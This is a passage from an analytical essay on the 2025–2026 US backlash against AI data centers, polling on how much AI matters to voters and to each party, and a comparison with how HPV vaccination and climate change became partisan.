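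Some of the complaints are exaggerated. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but defends data centers, points to an influential headline about a data center causing dry taps. The story was about the center's construction, not its normal use of water. His correction is fair, but it does not address the complaints of people who live beside gas turbines.

Residents can act on these complaints because a developer often needs a town council or county commission to rezone land or grant a permit, whereas a company can release a model without a council vote. Council members and commissioners hold public meetings and face voters who care a great deal about one site. They can refuse the application, change the zoning rules, or declare a moratorium while they write new ones. Utilities have some power too. In Ypsilanti, Michigan, the local authority suspended water deliveries to new data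 centers for six months, according to 404 Media's *An incomplete list of successful anti data center legislation*.

In Culpepper's terms, companies lose the advantage of quiet politics when voters care this much about an issue. Opposition this strong can also put officials in danger. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) recounts that after Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman, approved a project in 2026, someone fired 13 shots at his home and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS."

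### Kenilworth, New Jersey

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, proposed a $1.8 billion data center in Kenilworth, a town of 8,500 people. Residents of the surrounding county spoke against it at borough council meetings and held small demonstrations. The council approved it anyway, Spitfire News reports.

On 18 July, more than 30 people protested outside the municipal building, in rain and wildfire smoke. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize it, had seen an advertisement on Facebook and decided that Kenilworth needed more attention. The crowd included Democrats, Republicans and people annoyed with both parties. Humans First was the national co-host, but the protesters who spoke to Transformer's reporter knew little about it beyond its name, and Spaziani learned only that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. The protesters marched to the site, where CoreWeave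 still planned to build.

Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) describes a much larger fight that residents of Box Elder County, Utah, lost. County commissioners approved a 40,000-acre project backed by the television investor Kevin O'Leary, despite hundreds of opponents. Such defeats are easy to forget because the best-known figures about the movement cover only the projects it disrupted.

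### Projects blocked or delayed

| Period | Source of count | Projects | Planned investment | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to early 2025 | Data Center Watch | Not given | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
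| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The figures for spring 2025 come from Fortune, and those for spring 2026 from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For all of 2025, Data Center Watch counted $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026).

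"Blocked or delayed" covers very different outcomes. In the first count, delayed projects made up almost three quarters of the value, and they may still open. Headlines often omit this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* called all of them "successfully blocked." Some delays attributed to opposition may also have other causes. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 could be late, partly because of power shortages and permitting.

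The dollar figures are for planned investment, some of which companies might never have made. A developer can also take a rejected project elsewhere and meet opposition again, so a tracker could count the same investment twice. One developer that gave up in Georgia after local resistance tried again with an 800-acre site in Colleton County, South Carolina, where landowners sued and the county imposed a six-month moratorium.

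Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, uses a stricter test. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that, of the 16 stopped projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae had counted seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025. Its figures cannot be used to extend Data Center Watch's series, but they show that opposition kept stopping projects after the spring.

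Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026. The movement may not have weakened, because governments had begun to act before developers applied, and the total doesn't include projects that were never proposed. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several examples. Without having received any proposals, Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centers for six months, and Independence County, Arkansas, paused them until 2031.

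State legislators also filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026 and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine came within one House vote of the first statewide ban. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, later started a year-long moratorium on the largest new centers, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused new connections to the grid and ordered an audit.

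AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reports that voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans on data centers in the November midterms. Data Center Watch had counted 17 ballot measures in late September, and the two figures are hard to reconcile unless many places added measures after that. Data Center Watch also found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decided elections.

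### Polls and parties

| Pollster | When | Share opposed to a data center nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Voters evenly split |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 70% |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 61% |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | 75% |
| Decision Desk | Late summer 2026 | 69% |

The first and third rows come from Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), and the last two from TechRadar. Comparing figures from different pollsters is risky. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports a 12-point rise in four months, which implies that about 49% were opposed in the spring, when Gallup found 70%. Differences in wording or method probably explain much of that gap. But Heatmap and Annenberg each found a steep rise in their own series, so it is fairly certain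 that opposition grew.

Opposition is stronger among Democrats but crosses party lines. Gallup found 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans against a local data center, according to the news summary *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition*. Collins (2026) reports in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans lead 55% of the opposition. This may be because many projects are in rural, Republican areas.

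National politicians are more divided by party. In August 2026 Trump wrote that communities refusing data centers must want to be "backwards and poor," and that China "could not be happier," according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says communities that reject data centers*. After the midterms, some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium. If voters follow their leaders, the movement could lose its Republican supporters, though Republicans in places like Harpersville base their views more on local concerns than on what Democrats say.

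Several technology millionaires and Republican officials also blamed Chinese influence for the opposition, with little direct evidence (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). PolitiFact's fact-checkers concluded that politicians had exaggerated real but minor propaganda efforts (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Sam Lyman, who wrote one of the reports behind the theory, accepted that there was "organic opposition."

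These attacks resemble the ones on AI risk advocates, whose opponents traced the advocates' money to Open Philanthropy. Residents with no such donor were also suspected of being paid. So AI risk advocates might still have faced this kind of accusation if they had been quieter or had different funders, though it would have been harder to support.

Companies were more conciliatory. Fortune reports that Nvidia, Amazon and Google published plans to use less water, while investors argued online about whether the industry needed better messaging or had a deeper problem. Masley's impression is that the big AI companies mostly don't fight a county that opposes a project, because another county will accept it.

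### Did the movement borrow its ideas about AI?

The movement may have grown without the advocates' organizing but still depended on fears they had spread. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. In a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners, only 8% of opponents of data centers knew of one near their home, so most must be objecting at least partly to something other than noise they have heard themselves. The LessWrong post *The American people really hate data centers* argues that physical effects are mostly not the real objection, since data centers are now less popular than coal plants and arguments about costs and benefits change few minds.

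But respondents to the same survey did name other concerns, mostly about money, with 67% pointing to rising energy bills and 59% to the prospect that corporations would keep the gains from AI. A household can expect a data center fifty miles away to raise its bills. In Gallup's *Americans oppose AI data centers in their area* (2026), which let people give reasons in their own words, half of the opponents put resources such as water and electricity first, and negative views of AI were among the less common answers. In a survey by the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, nearly 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five factors on a list, including AI development, but people readily say they considered whatever a pollster mentions.

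National campaigners borrow more from AI risk arguments than local opponents do. An essay in The Guardian (2026) presents data center fights as a way to force safety rules on "runaway AI," and Truthout's *As towns and cities fight off data centers calls grow* opens with Sam Altman's boast about superintelligence before turning to local harms. Sanders made a video largely out of AI executives' remarks. Much of this material came from the companies rather than the advocates, although the executives had learned some of it from the same books.

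Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points while the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%. Pessimism about AI can't explain the rise, since it didn't change, but it may explain why people were ready to believe the worst about the buildings. Based on the evidence, I think earlier publicity about AI played a modest part in the national campaign and a very small one in the town meetings, where opponents could use arguments already familiar from fights over pipelines and fracking.

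 The singer Willie Nelson protested against both before he took up data centers, as Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) recalls.

### From data centers to safety rules

Public hostility to AI can evidently grow large without AI risk advocates. But the companies' mild response to residents doesn't show that they would have tolerated a safety law written by someone other than those advocates. A developer can move a data center to the next county, while an AI company can't escape California's rules on frontier models without giving up business there.

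The movement also does little to slow the most advanced AI. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked centers elsewhere. Frontier models are trained at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of none that opponents have blocked. He fears that voters will see a moratorium as the tough position on AI, and rules for the models themselves as a favor to the industry.

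Some advocates are more hopeful. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. Annenberg's polling so far offers little support for either the hope or the fear. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026, but the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

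## Voters' priorities and party divisions on AI, 2021–2026

People who fight a data center may well vote based on it, but few Americans seem to choose a member of Congress because of AI. This matters to the dispute over publicity because, in Culpepper's theory, companies keep their advantage until voters care enough about an issue to punish politicians over it. The date when Republicans and Democrats began to disagree also matters. If they split in 2023, when AI risk advocates were in the news, the advocates may have caused it, while a split in 2025 would suggest that the change of president did.

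### How much AI matters to voters

How pollsters ask about issue importance has a large effect on the answers. Gallup (2026) asks an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers telephone a random sample (1,200 adults in July 2026), and people can name more than one problem. The results have no separate category for AI, so most mentions of it presumably go under "advancement of computers/technology."

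That category stood at 1% in both December 2025 and September 2026 and never rose higher in between, according to the monthly figures in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In six of those ten months it was below half a percent. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. Some people who fear losing work to AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1% gave that answer.

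Open-ended poll questions pick up only the issues already on people's minds. A list can remind people of AI, but only if the pollster includes it. In February 2024, more than 14 months after ChatGPT's release, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how important each issue on a long list was to them (*Issue Positions and Importance*, 2024). The list included marijuana and student loans but not AI. It reflects what YouGov's staff thought worth asking about, so we can't tell from it how voters would have rated AI.

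By 2026 AI appeared in polls of voters' top issues, but it usually ranked low. Puck (2026), a news outlet, published an April survey in which voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from 16 options. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 2%, while 46% chose the cost of living as one or the other. A few weeks later, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 6% of 3,008 registered voters listed AI as one of their top two issues. The two surveys differed in more than their dates, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that AI had become a priority for more voters.

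Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests messages for Democrats, uses a method called maxdiff, in which respondents choose among a few issues at a time. The firm combines thousands of these choices into one ranking, which makes it possible to compare minor issues that hardly anyone would put first. Its report *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, based on 8,559 online respondents, although AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. A second report, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), ranks it 30th of 40 and describes it as "still below average in importance."

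| Poll | Date | What people did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | February 2024 | Rated the importance of each listed issue | Not on the list |
| Gallup | December 2025–September 2026 | Named problems in their own words | All technology: 1% or less |
| Blue Rose Research | January 2026 | Chose repeatedly among issues | 29th of 39 |
| Puck | April 2026 | Chose two of 16 issues | 3% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Gave their two top issues | 6% |

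These polls, except for Gallup's last months, came before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The break-in did not make AI a leading election issue either. In October, both parties' voters ranked the economy first (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The survey covered 5,062 adults, 3,917 of them registered voters (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). In Gallup's polling, the top issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

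On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites another survey, taken before the election, in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

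AI therefore began to matter a little to voters around 2025, at least two years after it became famous, and was still a minor issue by the 2026 midterms. Neither ChatGPT nor the advocates' publicity in 2023 made it something many people would vote on. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional aides put AI or data centers among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms, with hardly any difference between the parties.

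### Does AI outrank abortion and guns?

After Blue Rose published its January ranking, Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. AI did rank above those issues, but it was still in the bottom third of the list. Blue Rose had asked which issues were most important for America, not which would decide a person's vote.

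Other polls modestly support the claim. In Puck's survey, AI got 3%, gun rights 1% and abortion about 1%. On Gallup's open question in September, technology only tied with abortion at 1%, while guns got less than half a percent.

Fewer people also named abortion as a priority. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 1,146 adults listed up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in the coming year, and 4% mentioned abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year earlier. AI could therefore have overtaken abortion on such a measure without more people mentioning AI.

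People can also care about an issue that ranks low. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 46% called abortion very important to them and 58% said the same of guns. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 68% of Democrats considered gun violence a very big problem for the country. Someone can hold a strong view on guns, and even vote on it, while naming inflation as the country's main problem.

AI also appears urgent when pollsters ask about it separately. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 40% of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. Because that question didn't make voters choose between AI and other issues, the rankings are a better guide to how much AI matters in elections and whether voters would punish a vote against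 regulation.

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes the Blue Rose report on different grounds. The think tank, which once gave "alarmists" about AI its Luddite Award, objects that many of the questions were leading. One of the political advertisements Blue Rose tested claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. These are fair complaints about the questions on jobs and profits, but they have little bearing on the ranking.

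Fear of extinction seems to do surprisingly little to make AI a priority for voters. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 25% of all voters thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who put it there must have had other reasons. It is evidently easier for advocates to convince people of the risk than to get them to vote on it.

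Jain thinks this could change suddenly. He compares AI with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, which was unpopular in polls beforehand but hurt Republicans far more once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI important to voters, and Culpepper similarly expects a scandal to do so.

### Why worry, trust and support for rules are different

Worry about AI, distrust of AI companies and support for AI rules are separate attitudes that don't move together. A person can fear AI and doubt that officials are competent to regulate it, or trust OpenAI and still want the law to require safety tests.

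Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans, and asked how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, but trust in technology firms, trust in government and being on the left or right made no significant difference. Distrust of companies is therefore a poor measure of support for regulation. The results pool all seven countries, so they can't show that party loyalty is irrelevant in the United States.

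The American party figures also depend heavily on the question.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023: Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% | June 2025: Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024: Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% | February 2026: Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% |
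| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024: Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% | February 2026: Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% |
| OpenAI's reputation score | 2024: 1 point higher among Republicans | 2026: 12 points higher among Republicans |

The first row comes from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), which used Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults and counted independents who lean toward a party with that party. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, when only 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Worry among all adults stayed nearly constant after 2023, while Republicans became less worried and Democrats more so.

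The next two rows are from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Republicans had been 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust government regulation, but Democrats became 13 points more likely than Republicans to distrust it. Opinions about companies changed in the same direction but by less than half as much. The last row is from Axios (2026), which publishes an annual ranking of corporate reputations with the Harris Poll. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

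The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found that 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats were the party with the least confidence in the government to regulate AI, but also the party most likely to say it had done too little, so their distrust should not be read as opposition to rules.

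Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. The 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still large, probably because the question names two presidential candidates and so measures loyalty to them as much as opinions about AI. A more useful measure is the share who thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, which was 22% in each party on AI regulation, roughly twice the share for the economy.

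Neither party had a clear lead with the public on AI. In late 2025, the parties were almost level on the issue in YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues*, with about a fifth of respondents preferring each. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

In Balara's May poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The parties differed more on international cooperation. About six in ten Democrats favoured working with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act independently. An international AI treaty may therefore divide voters by party more easily than a domestic testing rule would, which is awkward for advocates who think only a treaty would be enough.

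### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on what happened in 2023 comes from elected officials in counties, towns and cities. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 of them about six months before ChatGPT's release and another 504 about six months after. Both surveys included the statement "AI should be regulated by the government."

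| Share who agreed | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The parties disagreed about AI regulation before ChatGPT existed and before most advocates had tried to reach the public. The gap was 32 points in 2022 and 16 points a year later. Democrats were also more supportive of many specific policies in both years, including rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. But the two parties expected fairly similar effects from AI. This looks like an ordinary disagreement about government, which Republicans extended to AI.

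The narrowing is less certain than the figures suggest. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rise in Republicans' support and the rise in Democrats' after adjusting for factors such as age, education and how the county had voted, although the overall rise was significant. They surveyed different officials each time, so they can't show that any particular Republican changed their mind. Local officials are also not typical voters.

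Even so, Republican officials did not turn against regulation in the months after ChatGPT's release. The second survey ran in May and June 2023, just after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. The survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the warnings, but if the warnings had provoked a partisan reaction among officials, it should have begun to appear in this survey.

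### Did voters follow their leaders or react to the advocates?

The later changes may have happened because voters adopted politicians' views after Trump returned to office in January 2025, much as party leaders helped to divide Americans over climate change. Alternatively, Republicans may have reacted against AI risk advocates and their allies. In that case, Republicans should have become less worried than Democrats, or more hostile to regulation, soon after the publicity of 2023.

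In August 2023, months after the pause letter, Republicans were still 13 points more likely than Democrats to be worried about AI. In 2024 the two parties had nearly the same opinion of OpenAI and of AI companies in general. Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in government regulation that year, but Joe Biden was president at the time.

The reversal on government had happened by the end of March 2025. When Pew surveyed 3,605 adults that month, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, according to Anderson and Bishop. The question was worded differently from the confidence question in the table above, so only the order of the parties is comparable. At the time of the survey, Trump was two months into his second term, the House had not yet passed its moratorium on state AI laws, and Leading the Future did not exist.

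Much of this reversal may have had little to do with AI, because people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 18 points more than trusted the United States. They had lost confidence in the people running American regulation rather than in regulation itself.

The change in companies' reputations is more specific to AI, since OpenAI did not change hands in 2025. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. Anthropic provides a rough test of this, because it sells much the same kind of product as OpenAI but angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties in 2026, which fits the idea that voters judged AI companies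 partly by their relationship with the president. However, Anthropic is also known for its concern with safety, which may have won over some Democrats who disliked the rest of the industry.

Party leaders' influence doesn't fully explain voters' worry about AI. Democrats' worry rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, and by only 5 points in the next two years. Concern about jobs probably accounts for some of the difference between the parties. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Some of the difference may also reflect whether people are starting their careers or nearing the end of them, since the young adults whose worry has grown lean Democratic.

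Republican voters also did not fully adopt their leaders' position on AI rules. Trump's officials spent 2025 attacking state AI laws as burdensome, but in early 2026 a majority of Republicans still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Their trust in the government and in AI companies had risen, but they still supported rules. Voters had begun to divide by party over trust, but not yet over the rules themselves.

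The dates are strong evidence against a direct reaction to the advocates, but an indirect one is still possible. Ted Cruz attacked RAND and its donors in September 2024, and Republican politicians who came to associate AI safety with the other party may have passed that attitude on to voters, even those who had never heard of Open Philanthropy. Polls of voters can't show whether this happened. They do suggest that advocates could still draw on a good deal of Republican support in 2026, and that the publicity of 2023 had not eliminated it.

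The same polls weaken the case that earlier publicity would have given the public a lasting view of AI. At the end of 2023, after a year of warnings and with a real product to worry about, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Within two years they were no longer the more worried party. A framing that advocates had established in 2016 would also have had to survive the change of president during those two years.

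## How HPV vaccination and climate change became partisan

Majorities in both parties still wanted more AI regulation in early 2026, but such agreement can end. Republicans and Democrats once worried about climate change almost equally, but a little over a decade later their levels of concern had diverged. Vaccines offer a narrower comparison, because US states began requiring one vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus with little dispute and then fought over requiring another, the HPV vaccine. The climate history is mainly a test of the framing claim, while the vaccine comparison tests whether quiet work can keep a measure out of party politics.

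### Two vaccines

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are viruses that spread through sex. Hepatitis B can lead to liver cancer, and HPV is the main cause of cervical cancer. In the 1990s the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B, and most states required the vaccine for school enrolment. In 2006 the CDC recommended HPV vaccination for girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of states considered requiring it for school, but in the following years only Virginia and Washington, D.C., did so. Merck, which made the vaccine, had agreed to build a factory in Virginia.

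The best-known explanation comes from Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, argue that the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines reached the public in different ways. State legislatures normally let public health boards decide which vaccines schools require, and the boards follow expert recommendations. Interest groups have little influence over these boards, so they have little reason to publicize the boards' work. Parents usually heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from a pediatrician they had chosen, and pediatricians of all political outlooks gave much the same advice.

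Merck wanted its HPV vaccine approved quickly, so it asked for fast-track approval, a procedure for serious diseases. Cervical cancer was the only disease caused by HPV that clearly qualified, so the first approval covered only girls and women. Merck then paid for a campaign to get state legislatures to require the vaccine. It worked through Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. As a result, many parents first heard of the vaccine in news stories about a political fight over whether schoolgirls should have to be vaccinated against a sexually transmitted disease.

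In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls. He was popular with religious conservatives, so his support might have calmed their opposition. But according to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reporters found that Merck had contributed to his campaign and hired one of his top aides to lobby him. The Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone received a shot under it. Reporters also revealed how much of the national campaign Merck had paid for. Some prominent supporters of the vaccine turned against the company, and Merck stopped lobbying.

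Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, writes that Merck hurried because GlaxoSmithKline was seeking approval for a rival vaccine and Merck wanted to dominate the market first. Without the fast track, he argues, regulators would have approved both vaccines for boys and girls about three years later, and insurance and public programs would have made them widely available without a mandate. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series. Hepatitis B coverage had stayed at about 90% of children throughout the HPV dispute.

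Two other facts support Kahan's account. Religious-right groups had publicly promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine's approval as long as legislatures did not make it compulsory. And in 2015 Rhode Island added it to the vaccines it requires for school through the ordinary administrative process. Rhode Island is only one small state, and it acted years after the national dispute, but its example suggests that states could have used the quieter administrative process for HPV too.

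### What the experiment tested

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, tested part of this explanation on 1,538 American adults in April and August 2007. They first measured each person's values on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They expected people who were both hierarchical and individualist to be the most suspicious of the vaccine, because compulsory vaccination might seem to condone sex among teenagers and would override parents.

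A group of 254 people gave their opinions of the vaccine without reading any arguments. Another 252 first read one argument for universal vaccination and one against, with no named source. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments, each next to a photograph of a fictional expert and a list of his books. Titles such as *The War on American Manhood* and *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia* made each expert's values obvious. The researchers paired experts with arguments at random, so the traditionalist expert sometimes defended the vaccine.

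Everyone answered seven questions, which the researchers combined into a four-point scale. A higher score means a person saw more risk and less benefit. These are the estimated scores for typical people of the two opposite types.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named source | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
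| Experts on the sides people would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The same experts on opposite sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Experts whose values were equally close to the reader's | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Balanced information more than tripled the disagreement. The disagreement grew further when an expert like themselves made the argument people already leaned toward and an expert unlike them made the opposing one. When the experts swapped sides, the disagreement became too small to be statistically significant.

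The arguments also made both types more worried. The average score among all readers rose from 2.31 to 2.81, more than the gap between the two types grew. So public debate may reduce support for a measure even among people inclined to like it. The Cultural Cognition Project describes another experiment with a similar result. People read one of two versions of a made-up news story about health experts who favoured compulsory HPV vaccination, and one version also mentioned "medical and political conflict" over the proposal. Readers of that version were less supportive, including those who generally approved of compulsory vaccination. Kahan acknowledges that this result has more than one plausible explanation.

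These experiments show that who argues, and whether people think there is a fight, can affect opinion. They don't compare a legislature with a health board, so the claim that the route mattered remains an inference from history. Among people who saw named experts, values and the choice of experts together explained only about 7% of the variation in opinion.

Kahan and Landrum write that the studies came early enough to change how the vaccine was introduced, but the first tests took place about two months after Merck had ended its lobbying. In October 2007 Kahan (2007), in *Cultural Advocacy and the HPV Vaccine*, still treated it as an open question whether the proposal would produce a new cultural conflict. His criticism was therefore not simply hindsight, but Merck had already made the choices he criticizes.

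### Other differences between the vaccines

Biology may explain some of what Kahan attributes to the vaccine's route to the public. *On the implications of desexualizing vaccines against sexually transmitted diseases* (Velan and Yadgar, 2017) points out that hepatitis B also spreads at birth, through blood, and through casual contact among small children. Doctors can therefore give the hepatitis B vaccine to newborns, and parents can accept it without thinking about sex. HPV strains that cause cancer spread almost exclusively through sex, and there is no medical reason to vaccinate very young children against them. Discussing the vaccine at age 12 is bound to be more uncomfortable.

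This objection is reasonable but incomplete. In the United States in 1990, heterosexual activity was the reported risk factor in 41% of acute hepatitis B cases and homosexual activity in another 9%. Hepatitis B was largely a sexually transmitted disease there, yet officials vaccinated children against it without emphasizing how it spread.

The first hepatitis B vaccine, introduced in 1982, was made from the blood of infected people, and officials aimed it at health workers, drug users, sex workers and gay men, among others. The AIDS epidemic then made both blood products and the association with gay men more frightening. After a safer version became available in 1986, health authorities presented the vaccine as a way to protect all infants from liver disease and cancer. Kahan and Landrum miss this history because they date the vaccine's approval to the late 1990s. The vaccine was adopted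 calmly in the 1990s, after a decade in which the public could have learned to see hepatitis B as a disease of stigmatized groups. The way an issue is first presented evidently does not always shape how people see it later, and it can be good when that early impression fades.

The HPV vaccine is an even less encouraging example for the framing claim. Merck advertised it as a cancer vaccine and tried to keep sexual behaviour out of the discussion. The company had a large budget, an effective product, a simple and accurate message, and time to plan its campaign before the vaccine went on sale. But magazines were calling it the "promiscuity" vaccine by June 2006, the month it was approved. AI risk advocates in 2016 had less money, no product to offer and a harder argument to explain.

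Some opposition also came before Merck's push for mandates. *How Did We Get Here*, a 2023 review of vaccine hesitancy, notes that people already had religious objections, disliked state power or distrusted drug companies. Some bioethicists doubted that a state should compel vaccination against a virus that doesn't spread in classrooms. Merck's push gave these people a reason to organize.

Low vaccination rates are not good evidence of political division either. The US vaccinated less than 40% of girls, while Australia reached about 70% and northern European countries about 80%. But schools give the vaccine in Australia and Britain, whereas American parents usually have to arrange it with a doctor. Kahan himself described American opinion in 2013 as more ambivalent than divided. His explanation is still plausible in a weaker form, in which Merck's campaign enlarged a dispute that would have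 existed anyway.

### Hepatitis B becomes political too

Hepatitis B vaccination took the quiet route, but expert advice still disrupted it, without any public campaign. In July 1999, federal health officials and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended postponing the first dose for most newborns because of concern about a preservative that contained mercury. They reversed this within about two months, once a version without the preservative was available, according to *Variation in hepatitis B immunization coverage rates associated with provider practices*. But hospitals had also stopped vaccinating many babies to whom the advice did not apply. Among infants whose mothers had not been tested for hepatitis B, coverage fell from 53% to 7%, according to *Hepatitis B Virus*, a 2026 review.

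A more political change came in December 2025, when the federal committee that recommends vaccines dropped its advice to vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B. The government had recently replaced the committee's members. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*, explains that the new members wanted parents and doctors to decide case by case. The technology news site Techdirt reports that a federal judge blocked the change in March 2026 and that the administration appealed. About a third of American newborns received no dose at birth in the first half of 2026.

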